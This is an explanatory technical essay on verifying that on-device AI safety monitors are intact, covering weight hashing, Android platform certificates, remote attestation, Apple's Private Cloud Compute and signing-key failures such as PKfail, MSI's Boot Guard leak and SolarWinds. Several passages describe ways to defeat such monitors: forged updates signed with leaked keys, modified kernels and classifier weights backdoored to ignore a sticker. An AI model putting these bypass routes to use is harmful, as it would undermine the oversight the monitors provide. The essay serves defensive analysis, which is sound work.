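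Sentry can also check training data against its suppliers' signatures as the GPU loads it. With small batches of images, the check took 13 per cent of the loading and preparation time, compared with 41 per cent for a CPU version. A developer could use it to detect pictures altered after the supplier signed them. The pictures with yellow stickers would still pass, because the supplier added the stickers before signing.

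Sentry alone can't fully verify a monitor. It hashes only the weights in GPU memory, so the tokenizer, templates and thresholds need a separate check. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the person who runs the check wants it to work. If a phone's owner wants to get rid of the monitor, the checking code needs protection too, for example as part of a signed system image. Sentry currently runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, so it would need to be adapted for use on a phone.

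### A separate signature or the system image's

The system image's signature already covers any model in the image, along with the runtime, the threshold and the other files. The phone checks the model's weights whenever it reads them from storage. If the phone maker trained the model and replaces it only through system updates, a separate signature on the model adds little on the phone.

A model signature is more useful than an image signature when a model passes between companies. It can stay with the weights from the company that trained them to the phone maker, and then to a robot maker that uses no phone software. An image signature covers the image as a whole and identifies only the company that signed it. If the phone maker received altered weights from a supplier, the image signature would protect the altered weights.

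Kliukovkin makes a similar distinction for servers. Signature checks for container images, the standard bundles in which servers receive software, can also cover models packaged that way, but models that arrive as loose files need a check in the program that downloads them. He advises against checking packaged models twice, because operators might then not fully trust either check.

A phone maker needs both the supplier's signature and its own when it puts another company's model into the system image. The maker's build system should check the supplier's signature, convert the model and test the result before signing the image. The phone can't check the supplier's signature itself, because it never receives the original weights. The maker should therefore keep the original files, the calibration file and the conversion settings so that an auditor can repeat the conversion.

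The second case is a split monitor, whose code is in the system image and whose weights are downloaded by the phone between system updates. A single check after the download wouldn't detect later changes, so the phone should either check the weights every time it loads them or store them so that the kernel verifies each block as it is read.

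## Platform certificates, device certification and remote attestation

A phone checks signatures locally, so a parent or a remote server can't observe the process. People who want outside assurance often ask whether the platform is "certified", which can mean three unrelated things. On Android, a platform certificate identifies apps that the phone's maker signed with a particularly powerful key. Device certification means that a testing programme has approved a phone, chip or operating system. In remote attestation, hardware in the device signs a description of the software the device started.

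### Android's platform certificate

Every Android app carries its developer's signature, which Android uses mainly to check that an update comes from the same developer as the original. Phone makers sign their core software with a platform key. This key is powerful because one of the packages signed with it defines Android's built-in permissions.

Android lets the user decide whether to grant many permissions, such as access to the camera. It grants permissions with the protection level "signature" without asking the user, but with few exceptions only to apps signed with the same certificate as the package that defined the permission. One of these permissions, INJECT_EVENTS, lets an app send touches and keystrokes to any window on the phone. Another, READ_FRAME_BUFFER, lets an app capture the screen.

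An app signed with the platform key can also share the system's identity. Android normally gives each app its own user ID, which the kernel uses to keep apps out of each other's files. Apps that share the identity android.uid.system all run under user ID 1000, as does much of Android itself. Google has advised developers against shared identities since Android 10, but the system identity still exists.

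These powers make a big difference to a nudity filter that has to examine the whole screen. An ordinary developer's filter needs the user's consent to record the screen, and a teenager can withdraw that consent or uninstall the app. The maker's own filter can capture the screen without asking. If it is preinstalled, the user also can't disable it in Android's standard settings app, which blocks the Disable button for preinstalled software with the platform signature. An assistant with the same signature could operate a banking app by simulating the user's touches.

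The same powers make mistakes more dangerous. If image-decoding code runs under the system identity, an attacker who exploits a bug in it with a malicious image gets the system's access. In a safer design, a small platform-signed program captures the screen and passes the image to a separate process with no permissions. That process runs the classifier and can return only a score.

A platform signature doesn't mean that an app is in the read-only system image. Device makers sign the image with a different key, and Android checks the two signatures at different times.

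| | In the system image | On the writable userdata partition |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with the platform key | Verified boot protects the file, and the app can get signature permissions | The app can get signature permissions, but verified boot doesn't protect the file |
| Signed with another key | Verified boot protects the file, but the app gets no platform signature permissions | An ordinary app |

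An update can move a filter from the top left cell to the top right, because Android stores the new version on the userdata partition. Since Android 15, a maker must list the platform permissions that a platform-signed app from outside the image may receive. This limits the damage if someone steals the platform key, which has happened to several makers. Preinstalled apps with other signatures can get some powerful permissions, but only if the maker puts them on a separate list in the image.

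### What certification schemes test

Google publishes compatibility rules for each Android version and an automated test suite that device makers run on their own devices. A maker that wants to include the Play Store also needs Google's Play Protect certification, which requires further tests, including a malware scan of the preinstalled apps. Most of the tests check that apps will work as their developers expect and that security features such as verified boot are present.

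The rules do set error limits for one use of AI, face unlocking, which usually relies on a trained model. In Android's strongest class of biometric unlocking, a phone may accept a random stranger no more than once in 50,000 attempts, and photographs, masks and similar tricks may succeed at most 7 per cent of the time. Certification can therefore cover a model's behaviour if the scheme defines a task, a test and a limit. As of Android 16, the rules set no comparable limits for nudity filters or for a language model's refusals.

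PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm founded with several testing laboratories, concentrates on the root of trust. At Level 1, a laboratory reviews the developer's answers to a questionnaire. At Level 2, it spends a limited time trying to break the chip's protections with software, and at Level 3 it adds physical attacks. These tests can show that a chip protects its keys well, but they don't cover a classifier running on it.

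Common Criteria, an international standard, is more flexible. The maker writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims and the exact version to test. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. A maker could include a claim about its monitor's miss rate, but phone makers usually follow a standard profile that covers matters such as encryption, secure start-up and updates. The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient.

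| Scheme | Who tests | What the result applies to | AI model examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android compatibility and Play Protect | The maker runs the tests, and Google approves | A device model and its software build | Only biometric unlocking |
| PSA Certified | An independent laboratory | A named version of a chip, system software or device | No |
| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory, under a national body | One version in one configuration | Only if the security target includes it |

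### One attestation request on an Android phone

Suppose a video-chat service for children admits only phones with an intact nudity filter in the system image. Certification of the phone's design can't tell the service what a particular phone is running today. Android key attestation comes closer:

1. The service's server picks a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chat app.
2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware, which is either an isolated part of the main processor or a separate chip. The hardware creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
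3. The hardware signs a certificate for the new public key. The certificate contains the challenge and a description of the phone. This includes whether the bootloader is locked, which key verified the system, whether verified boot succeeded, the VBMeta digest and the date of the latest security patch.
4. The app sends the certificate to the server, along with the chain of certificates that links it to a Google root key.
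5. The server checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the challenge with the one it sent. It then applies its own policy. It might require a locked bootloader, a digest from its list of approved images and a patch less than 90 days old.
6. The app signs its login with the new private key, so the server can tell that the login comes from the phone that made the certificate.

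The challenge prevents an attacker from sending a certificate made before he modified the phone. An app can't falsify the start-up details either, because the secure hardware receives them from the bootloader before any app runs.

The VBMeta digest also identifies the weights of a classifier in the image, provided the server has a record of which digest belongs to which image. Outsiders can match digests to images for Pixel phones, but other makers may not publish complete images, in which case the service has to trust the maker's claim.

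If the classifier arrives as a separate download, the digest does not cover it. The chat app could compute the classifier's hash and report it, but the server would be relying on ordinary software on the phone. The certificate also names the app that requested it, but Android fills in that name, so an attacker who controls Android can change it.

This kind of attestation describes how the phone started, so if someone takes over the kernel at noon, a certificate made at one o'clock will still contain the correct digest.

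The server's policy also determines which operating systems it accepts. On some phones, an owner can install another operating system, register its key and lock the bootloader again. The hardware then reports a "self-signed" system, which may be as secure as the original, but a strict server will still refuse it. Many app developers leave this decision to Google's Play Integrity service, which can check whether an app is running on a genuine, certified Android device. The chat service can't tell from that result whether the phone has a nudity filter.

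### Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In PCC, the phone is the verifier, and the server has to prove what software it runs. This proof is needed because the model can't work on an encrypted prompt, so anyone who controls the server's software could read the user's questions.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, describes servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Apple protects the code and model files the same way it protects the signed system volume on a Mac. It also left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to control a server, and general-purpose logging. If the approved software included these tools, a server could run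 only that software and still let staff copy users' data.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for servers that can run the model it needs. A relay operated by another company hides the phone's network address, and Apple's load balancer returns a small group of servers without learning who the user is.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attested measurements, the hashes of its software. It looks for a release with the same measurements in a public transparency log.
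3. The phone encrypts the request with a key, then encrypts that key for the servers that passed.
4. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Encryption enforces the phone's decision. Apple could install a server with unlisted software in its data centre, but that server would have no key to decrypt the request. The anonymous routing prevents someone who has broken into a single server from directing a chosen person's requests to it. The attacker would need to compromise much of the system to be confident of reaching that person.

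Before a server enters service, Apple photographs its components in high resolution, seals it and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that phones require only after these checks.

### How a transparency log works

A log usually stores its entries in a hash tree. With four software releases, a to d, the operator first hashes each one to get Lₐ, L_b, L_c and L_d, and then computes the root:

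R₄ = H( H(Lₐ ‖ L_b) ‖ H(L_c ‖ L_d) )

The operator proves that release b is in the log by supplying two values, Lₐ and H(L_c ‖ L_d). A phone can use these and b to compute the root and compare it with the signed one. The proof stays short as the log grows, with about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log of a million entries.

Adding a fifth release gives a new root:

R₅ = H( R₄ ‖ L_e )

Anyone who kept R₄ can check with this formula that the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator deletes b or alters one byte of it, the first part of the formula no longer equals R₄. (Apple compares its log to the one behind iMessage's key verification, which may differ from this example in detail.)

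The operator could also maintain two logs, one for researchers and another for selected phones. Each log would pass its own checks, so outsiders could discover the deception only by collecting and comparing the roots that different users receive.

A log can't stop Apple from signing a harmful release and adding it, and phones would accept that release because it is in the log. But the log would keep permanent evidence of the release, which may deter a company that has a reputation to lose. The deterrent works only if someone reads the entries and understands the software behind them. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) grades transparency by whether the company itself, a third party or the wider community reviews the system.

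Apple promises to publish the software image within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or when relevant updates become available, if that is sooner. The phone sends data only to servers whose software is listed in the log, but it can't ensure that anyone has inspected that software. It may therefore send data for up to three months to a server whose software outsiders haven't yet had the chance to inspect.

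Other makers could use such a log for their own releases. Lasker et al. (2026) define an architecture for signed statements that is meant to work across supply chains, so it could in principle cover statements about AI models too.

### What researchers and auditors can inspect

In October 2024 Apple opened its research tools to the public. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac and 16 GB of memory can check that the log is consistent, download a release and run it in a virtual machine, where they can modify and debug the software. Apple also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the phone that decides whether to trust a server. Apple offers up to $1 million for a flaw that lets an attacker run any code on the servers remotely, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Belfiore (2026), in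 *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Apple paid one researcher $150,000.

These tools are better suited to checking privacy than to checking the AI. The virtual machine runs demonstration models, and in promising to publish images, Apple mentions the operating system, applications and executables, but not the weights of the production models. Without those weights, a researcher can still look for code that copies a user's prompt to the wrong place. If a company used the same design to host a safety monitor, outsiders would need the monitor's weights to check it, or at least a way to test it as often as they liked.

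Settings that change while a server is running also need attention. The contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a section on adjustable settings and downloaded assets that manage a server's behaviour between restarts. It isn't clear from the heading how much these settings can control, but a monitor's threshold would be an obvious candidate.

Apple also commissions audits and publishes a quarterly report in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the previous twelve months. The auditor examines how Apple prepares and verifies the servers and protects the information in them, processes that researchers can't check by downloading software. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

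### PCC on Google Cloud and NVIDIA hardware

Apple announced in June 2026 that PCC would also run outside its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* confirms that the company is using Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs for new Apple Intelligence workloads, including complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Servers with Apple's own chips remain in use.

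On those older servers, Apple designs the processor, writes the system software, signs it and issues the certificates. On Google Cloud, Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, but several other companies supply the hardware. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server, NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to data on the GPU, and Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server starts correctly.

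Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. If an attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance of defeating each root, the chance of forging both statements would be 0.01 per cent. But genuine attestation doesn't prevent leaks. User data passes through both the processor and the GPU, so if each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak, the chance of a serious leak from at least one would be nearly 2 per cent. Adding vendors can therefore make attestation harder to forge while creating more places where data can leak.

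Google also has physical custody of these servers. Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, which makes it harder to slip in a counterfeit machine, but the ledger alone can't reveal tampering with a machine already on the list.

Confidential computing, the general name for this kind of hardware isolation, is supposed to protect a virtual machine even from the server's own operating system. Apple doesn't rely on that alone. It treats everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application code as part of the trusted base, and says its transparency rules apply to all of it. This makes the trusted base much larger than Anderson would have liked, but it should let researchers examine the host software that an attacker would use to spy on the virtual machine. Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software for this purpose.

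The evidence for the new arrangement is still thin. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Apple had not yet implemented all the protections. Apple said it would add them gradually during the summer preview and publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in the year. Apple's public statements do not make clear whether all of them are now in place. The latest audit period that Apple lists ended on 30 April 2026, more than a month before the announcement.

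Khaleej Times' *iOS 27 beta reveals new privacy feature for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes a permission prompt that users see before certain features send data to Google Cloud. Users learn from the prompt where Apple intends to send their data, but they can't use it to check where the data went. In a question on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer wanted attestation that would show where a given request was processed.

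### From a correct digest to a good monitor

Suppose all six steps of the attestation to the children's chat service succeed. The phone is genuine, nobody has tampered with its kernel, and the digest matches the maker's latest image. The children still have no protection during the service's video calls, because the filter in that image covers only the maker's own messaging app.

The service could have caught this when it drew up its list of approved digests. Attestation identifies the image the phone started, but someone still has to find out what the filter in that image does. A certification scheme could help by testing the filter and listing the image's digest in the certificate. The server could then link a phone it has never seen to a measured miss rate.

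An update breaks that connection. Suppose a laboratory tests an image in January and finds that the filter misses 1 per cent of nude pictures. In March the maker releases a new image that repairs a dangerous flaw in the kernel and also contains a new classifier. If the service accepts only the January digest, it shuts out the families who installed the repair. If it accepts anything the maker has signed, it admits phones with a filter that the laboratory never tested. Repeating the test for every release would solve the problem, at a cost that rises with each update. (Regulators of medical devices have another approach, which is to approve some planned changes to a model in advance.)

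If the phone downloads its classifier separately, the service may not detect a change, because the phone will still report the January digest.

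## Lost, leaked and misused signing keys

Boot checks, model signatures and attestation can show that someone with the right private key signed the software on a device. A maker who relies on a built-in monitor also needs to sign only builds that it has approved, which was the second premise of the argument for such a monitor. That premise can fail in four ways:

- Someone steals or leaks the private key, and an outsider signs software with it.
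- The maker ships products that trust a test key, which many other companies may hold.
- The maker uses the right key on a build that an intruder has altered.
- A person with the authority to sign approves something harmful.

In each case the device verifies the signature correctly and accepts the software.

### Stolen keys: Android's platform certificates

On 30 November 2022 Google published a report with evidence that someone had signed malware with phone makers' platform keys. Google's Łukasz Siewierski had filed the report on 11 November. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) summarises the report, which listed ten platform certificates and samples of the malware. 9to5Google looked up the samples on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, and linked keys to Samsung, LG, the chip designer MediaTek and two smaller companies, but couldn't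 identify the owner of every key.

An attacker with a platform key can give malware the system's identity and can also replace an existing app. On at least some phones, Samsung had signed its assistant Bixby with a leaked key, so Android would have accepted a malicious version as an ordinary update.

Nobody has publicly explained how the keys leaked. Rapid7 briefly examined the malware and found adware, which is an odd use for such powerful keys and may mean that they had circulated widely. It is also unclear when the keys leaked. Google said it learned of the problem in May 2022, but VirusTotal had first scanned some of the samples in 2016. Samsung said in a statement, included in iPhone in Canada's *Samsung’s Android App-Signing Security Key Leaks, Used to Sign Malware Apps* (2022), that it had issued patches since 2016 and knew of no security incidents. Yet 9to5Google reported that Samsung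 had released apps signed with leaked keys only days before the 9to5Google article.

Google told the makers to replace their keys and find the cause of the leak, according to extracts in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*. Google also urged them to sign far fewer apps with the platform key. It added detection for the malware to Play Protect and to the tests that scan new system images. Replacing the key takes time because a phone gets its maker's new platform certificate in a new system image. A phone that no longer receives system updates will keep trusting the old key.

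Rapid7 points out that phone makers sign over-the-air system updates with different keys, so the thieves couldn't use the platform keys to push a malicious update to every phone.

Leaked platform keys could still have been used to defeat a safety monitor. Suppose a nudity filter is a preinstalled app signed with one of these keys. Android will accept a forged version signed with the same key as an update and run it instead of the copy in the system image. The phone will still pass verified boot and report the correct VBMeta digest. Attackers usually have to trick someone into installing a forged update, but a teenager who wants to remove the blur would install it willingly. A factory reset would restore the original filter.

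A thief with the key that signs the system image could replace much more, including the kernel. A remote server might still detect the forgery, because the forged image has a different digest from every image the maker has published. But the bootloader supplies that digest, so the digest is unreliable if the thief can sign bootloaders too.

### The keys behind Secure Boot on a PC

Most PCs use firmware that follows a standard called UEFI. Firmware is the software that runs before the operating system, and UEFI's form of verified boot is Secure Boot. The PC stores two keys or sets of keys and two lists for it:

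| Item | What it contains | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One public key, normally the PC maker's | Changes to the key-exchange keys |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Public keys, typically the PC maker's and Microsoft's | Changes to the two lists |
| Allowed list (db) | Keys and hashes of acceptable boot programs | What the PC may start |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Keys and hashes that the PC must reject | Exceptions to the allowed list |

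When the PC starts, the firmware rejects a bootloader that is on the forbidden list and accepts any other only if its hash or signer is on the allowed list. This check doesn't use the platform key, but anyone with the private half of that key can approve a new key-exchange key and use it to change either list. They can then make the PC start software that its maker never approved, with Secure Boot still on.

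### Test keys in finished products: PKfail

PC makers often buy their firmware from specialists such as American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI included a test platform key in its code and apparently expected each PC maker to replace it before selling any PCs, but many didn't. Binarly, a firmware security firm, found the problem by scanning tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade, and described it in *PKfail* in July 2024.

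Binarly found an untrusted platform key in more than 10 per cent of the firmware images it examined, and in 8 per cent of those from the most recent four years. It found 22 such keys on almost 900 devices, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, and unrelated companies had shipped the same keys.

Many of the certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" in the issuer's name, but the firmware doesn't act on such warnings, so a person had to notice the name and replace the key. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature*, an advisory from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, explains that UEFI looks for a key only in the PC's own database.

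Binarly also found the private half of one key in a public GitHub repository. An employee of a company that builds devices for other brands had probably put it there. The file was encrypted, but its password had only four characters. AMI had shared its test keys with business partners, so nobody can say how many people have copies of the others.

The firmware can rewrite the platform key, so makers could fix PKfail with an update. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* recommends replacing the key and treating every affected device as compromised. That means also checking the key-exchange keys and both lists, since someone may already have changed them. Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the platform key.

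Matrosov and Pagani (2025) re-examined Binarly's collection some months later in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. They found that the share of affected devices had fallen sharply after the disclosure, with none among the devices released so far in 2025. This is good evidence that makers changed their habits, but weaker evidence about PCs already in use, because corrected firmware only helps owners who install it.

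Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) quotes Intel's admission that some production systems also used example keys from its reference code. Matrosov and Pagani describe how Google's researchers found that AMD processors relied on an example key from a NIST publication to check microcode, the internal code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. An attacker with administrator rights could forge microcode that the processor would accept.

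On a PC with an AI safety monitor, a compromised platform key would let someone start a modified kernel. The monitor's files could remain unchanged while the kernel let other programs bypass the monitor. On most PCs the owner can turn Secure Boot off, but an employer's server may then refuse the PC's connection. With the platform key, the owner could run the modified kernel and keep Secure Boot on.

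### Keys fixed in hardware: the Boot Guard leaks

Secure Boot works only if the firmware itself is genuine. Many PCs with Intel processors use Boot Guard to check the first part of the firmware before it runs. The chain has four steps:

1. At the factory, the PC maker burns the hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset.
2. The root key signs a file called the Key Manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key.
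3. The second key signs the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the firmware.
4. When the PC starts, it checks these signatures and hashes in order before it runs the boot block.

A fuse is a tiny part of a chip that the factory can set permanently. Storing the hash of the maker's key in fuses keeps malware from replacing the hash, but it also keeps the maker from replacing a leaked key. Some chips have room for a replacement key, but the maker has to plan for that before selling them.

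In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into the PC maker MSI. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the group demanded $4 million and began publishing the stolen data after MSI, by the group's account, refused to pay. Matrosov and Pagani count four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. (Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gives 166 devices instead of 116, which looks like a typing error.)

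The stolen data included the private keys for both manifests. If only the key for the Boot Policy Manifest had leaked, MSI could have used its root key to approve a new one. Because the root key leaked too, MSI had no trustworthy key with which to approve a replacement. Binarly warned that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design. It also examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign of malicious changes.

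MSI advised its customers to download firmware only from its official site. Following that advice protects owners from installing forged firmware by accident, but it doesn't stop someone from installing it on purpose. *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak* reports that Intel told Decipher that system manufacturers generate these keys and that they are not Intel's signing keys. Even so, a security feature of Intel's platform no longer worked on the affected PCs.

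Other companies lost such keys before and after MSI. A 2022 leak of Lenovo firmware code contained five Boot Guard keys and one other signing key, which affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 Binarly learned that Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, had left two private keys in a firmware package that anyone could download. Binarly found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that used the keys.

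CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* reported in October 2025 that Clevo had apparently withdrawn the firmware package containing the keys but had announced no public remedy. The security company SentinelOne says in *CVE-2025-11577* that a firmware update alone can't revoke the keys. Owners need firmware with new keys if their hardware supports replacing them, or new hardware if it doesn't.

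To use a leaked Boot Guard key, an attacker also has to write to the chip that stores the firmware. This requires physical access or a way through the PC's update system, so a web page or an unprivileged app can't do it directly. The shift manager who wants a faster warehouse robot has physical access. If the robot's computer trusts a leaked key, he could install firmware that starts a modified system with a higher speed limit, and reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the firmware.

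Measured boot offers some protection here. SentinelOne recommends tying the disk's encryption key to the measurements in the PC's security chip, so that the disk won't unlock normally if the firmware has changed. The robot would then not work until an engineer had looked at it.

### The right key on the wrong build: SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2020 the company signed and distributed versions of Orion that contained a backdoor. The attackers had changed the software before it was signed, so they didn't need SolarWinds' private key. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

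The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, reports in *SUNSPOT* that malware on a build server replaced one source file while the server was compiling Orion and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds said nobody had modified its source code repository, according to SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact, initial access vector*. A developer could therefore have reviewed every line in the repository without finding the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the backdoored build and delivered it through its normal update process (Krebs on Security, 2021).

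The attackers made a trial run in October 2019, and the malicious updates went out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds acknowledged the problem on 13 December. The next day it told the US securities regulator that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. In May 2021 it estimated that the attackers had gone on to hack fewer than 100 customers. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that this number was lower because many customers never installed the update or had no internet connection on the affected network, and because the attackers chose their targets.

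Prologic's *New Digital Certificate*, a reseller's copy of SolarWinds' notice, gives 8 March 2021 as the date for revoking the certificate and says that the company had also used it to sign products not known to be affected. An incident in one product therefore forced SolarWinds to deal with signatures on several others.

Tampering with an AI monitor before its image is signed is harder to detect than a stolen key. An intruder on the phone maker's build server could swap the classifier's weights after the maker has tested them. The maker would then unknowingly sign the altered image, publish its digest and add it to a transparency log. The phone would pass its boot checks, and a children's chat service would find the digest on its approved list.

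A signature from the team that trained the model can help if someone checks it on another computer after the build. Testing the finished image would also be more useful than testing the files that went into it. The test will immediately show if the intruder's classifier misses most nudity, but it probably won't expose a backdoor that responds only to a particular sticker.

### An authorised person approves something harmful

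XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how one contributor gradually won the trust of its volunteer maintainers and gained the right to change its code. The contributor then added a backdoor aimed at sshd, the program that handles remote logins. The case became public in 2024. Enyedi cites a study that found that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on the XZ libraries, directly or indirectly.

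This was an open-source project, but an employee of a device maker with one key for millions of phones could abuse their authority in the same way. Replacing the keys wouldn't solve the problem, since the contributor used access that the project had given them. Sigstore's short-lived certificates would have tied the release to the contributor's account, but people trusted that account.

An employee could disable a phone's nudity filter by raising its threshold to 1, but a colleague reviewing the change would probably ask why. If the employee instead supplies retrained weights with a backdoor, the reviewer sees 300 million numbers that differ from last month's. Legitimate retraining also changes nearly all of them, so the reviewer can't detect the backdoor by comparing the two sets.

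Signers can also approve harmful software by mistake. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found a Microsoft-signed boot program with a flaw that lets an attacker bypass Secure Boot.

### Which checks still work

Several checks beyond the device's own signature check can reveal a bad build, depending on how it came to be signed.

| What happened | The device's signature check | Comparison with the maker's published digests | Independent rebuild from the approved files |
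|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider signed with a stolen or test key | Accepts it | Usually shows a mismatch | Shows a mismatch |
| An intruder altered the build | Accepts it | Finds a match | Shows a mismatch |
| An authorised person approved harmful files | Accepts it | Finds a match | Finds a match |

A maker therefore needs to protect its keys and build process, and control who can approve files for the build.

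### Keeping the keys in hardware and offline

The usual advice is to keep private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request but won't export the key. Binarly recommends this to PC makers, and doing so would have kept keys out of MSI's source code and Clevo's download package. Existing tools can make using a module awkward. Binarly complained in 2023 that most tools for generating Boot Guard and similar signing keys are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file.

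A hardware security module makes a signing key hard to extract, but its main limit is that anyone who can reach the module can still misuse the key, as a reader commented under Schneier on Security's *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (2022). At SolarWinds, a module would still have signed the altered build. The module does help after an intrusion, because once the maker cuts off access, an attacker who never had a copy of the key can't sign anything else. If the module also keeps a reliable log, the maker can work out which signatures to distrust.

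The maker can further protect its most important key, the root key, by storing it in a safe on equipment with no network connection and taking it out only to approve the working keys that sign daily builds. If a working key leaks, the maker uses the root key to approve another one. The maker still has to get devices to reject the old key, which is the problem of revocation. If the root key itself leaks, as MSI's did, a device with only one fused hash cannot recover.

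### One key or many

Separate keys limit what an attacker can do with any one of them. Because Android uses different keys for platform signing and updates, a leak of platform keys did not compromise system updates. SolarWinds used one certificate for several products and had to replace it for all of them.

PC makers differ widely in how many platform keys they use. Between 2021 and 2024, Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. They point out that a small number of keys is easier to store and track, but that a leaked key affects fewer devices when a maker uses many.

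A calculation shows what a maker can expect from the choice. Suppose any key has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. A maker with one key has a 1 per cent chance of losing its whole range. If the maker gives 100 equally popular products a key each, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak rises to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

but each leak affects only a hundredth of the devices. The average loss is the same in both cases, 1 per cent of devices per year. The maker has swapped a rare disaster for frequent small ones, which is usually a good trade, since it can repair or recall one product much more easily than all of them.

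That assumes the maker stores the keys separately, since keys kept in one folder can all be stolen together. MSI lost 27 firmware-signing keys in a single leak.

Keys should also differ by role. The key that signs new classifier weights each month is needed often, so it is at higher risk than the key for the system image. If the phone accepts the weights key only for weights, a thief could use it to replace the classifier but not the code that calls it. But that code couldn't detect a bad classifier with a valid signature.

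### Building the software more than once

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same files and follows the same instructions gets exactly the same bytes. The maker can then build the image on separate computers and compare hashes before signing. To add a backdoor the way the SolarWinds attackers did, an intruder would have to make the same change on every computer.

According to Vumetric's *SolarWinds CEO describes overhauled Orion build system* (2021), SolarWinds now runs three build environments in parallel and compares their outputs for unexpected differences. This comparison can miss a backdoor if the environments are not well separated, for example if all three use the same compromised compiler or one administrator's password gives access to all three.

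Enyedi recommends keeping a signed record of how each build was made, in a format called SLSA. The record lists the system that made the build, the build's instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used. An investigator can use it to find every product that contains a bad component. But a compromised build system might record false details, so the record doesn't replace a second build.

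AI models make this harder because training on GPUs often gives slightly different weights each time. The order of the calculations can vary, and computers round at every step. A maker therefore can't easily check a trained model by training it again and comparing hashes. It can instead treat the finished weights as a fixed input and require every later step, including conversion for the phone, to be exactly reproducible. Liu and Tsai's experiments with converted models suggest this is feasible if the converter records every setting.

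A second build also can't help if the approved files are harmful. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its official release would have reproduced the backdoor.

### Requiring several signatures

A maker can give three people separate keys and require signatures from any two. An attacker then has to compromise two keys, and the maker can still release updates if one person loses theirs. If p is the probability that any one key is compromised, and the three are independent, the rule fails with probability

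3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two keys can be compromised, and the second covers the case where all three are. With p = 1%, the result is 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent, roughly one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key.

Now suppose the three people receive the image from one build server and sign whatever it produces. If the server also has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of a bad release is

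1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.000298) ≈ 1.03%

The shared server removes nearly all the benefit. The signers can recover much of it if each builds the image independently and signs only if the hash matches. If each key and each signer's build server carries a 1 per cent risk, each signer has a 1.99 per cent chance of failing. With that number, the formula gives about 0.12 per cent.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had a version of the shared-server problem in February 2025. As Random Number Digest (2025) recounts, Bybit required several signatures to move money out of its offline wallet, but thieves had compromised the interface that the signers used. It showed them false information, and they approved a transaction that let the thieves steal nearly $1.5 billion. The signers needed a way to check the transaction that didn't depend on that interface.

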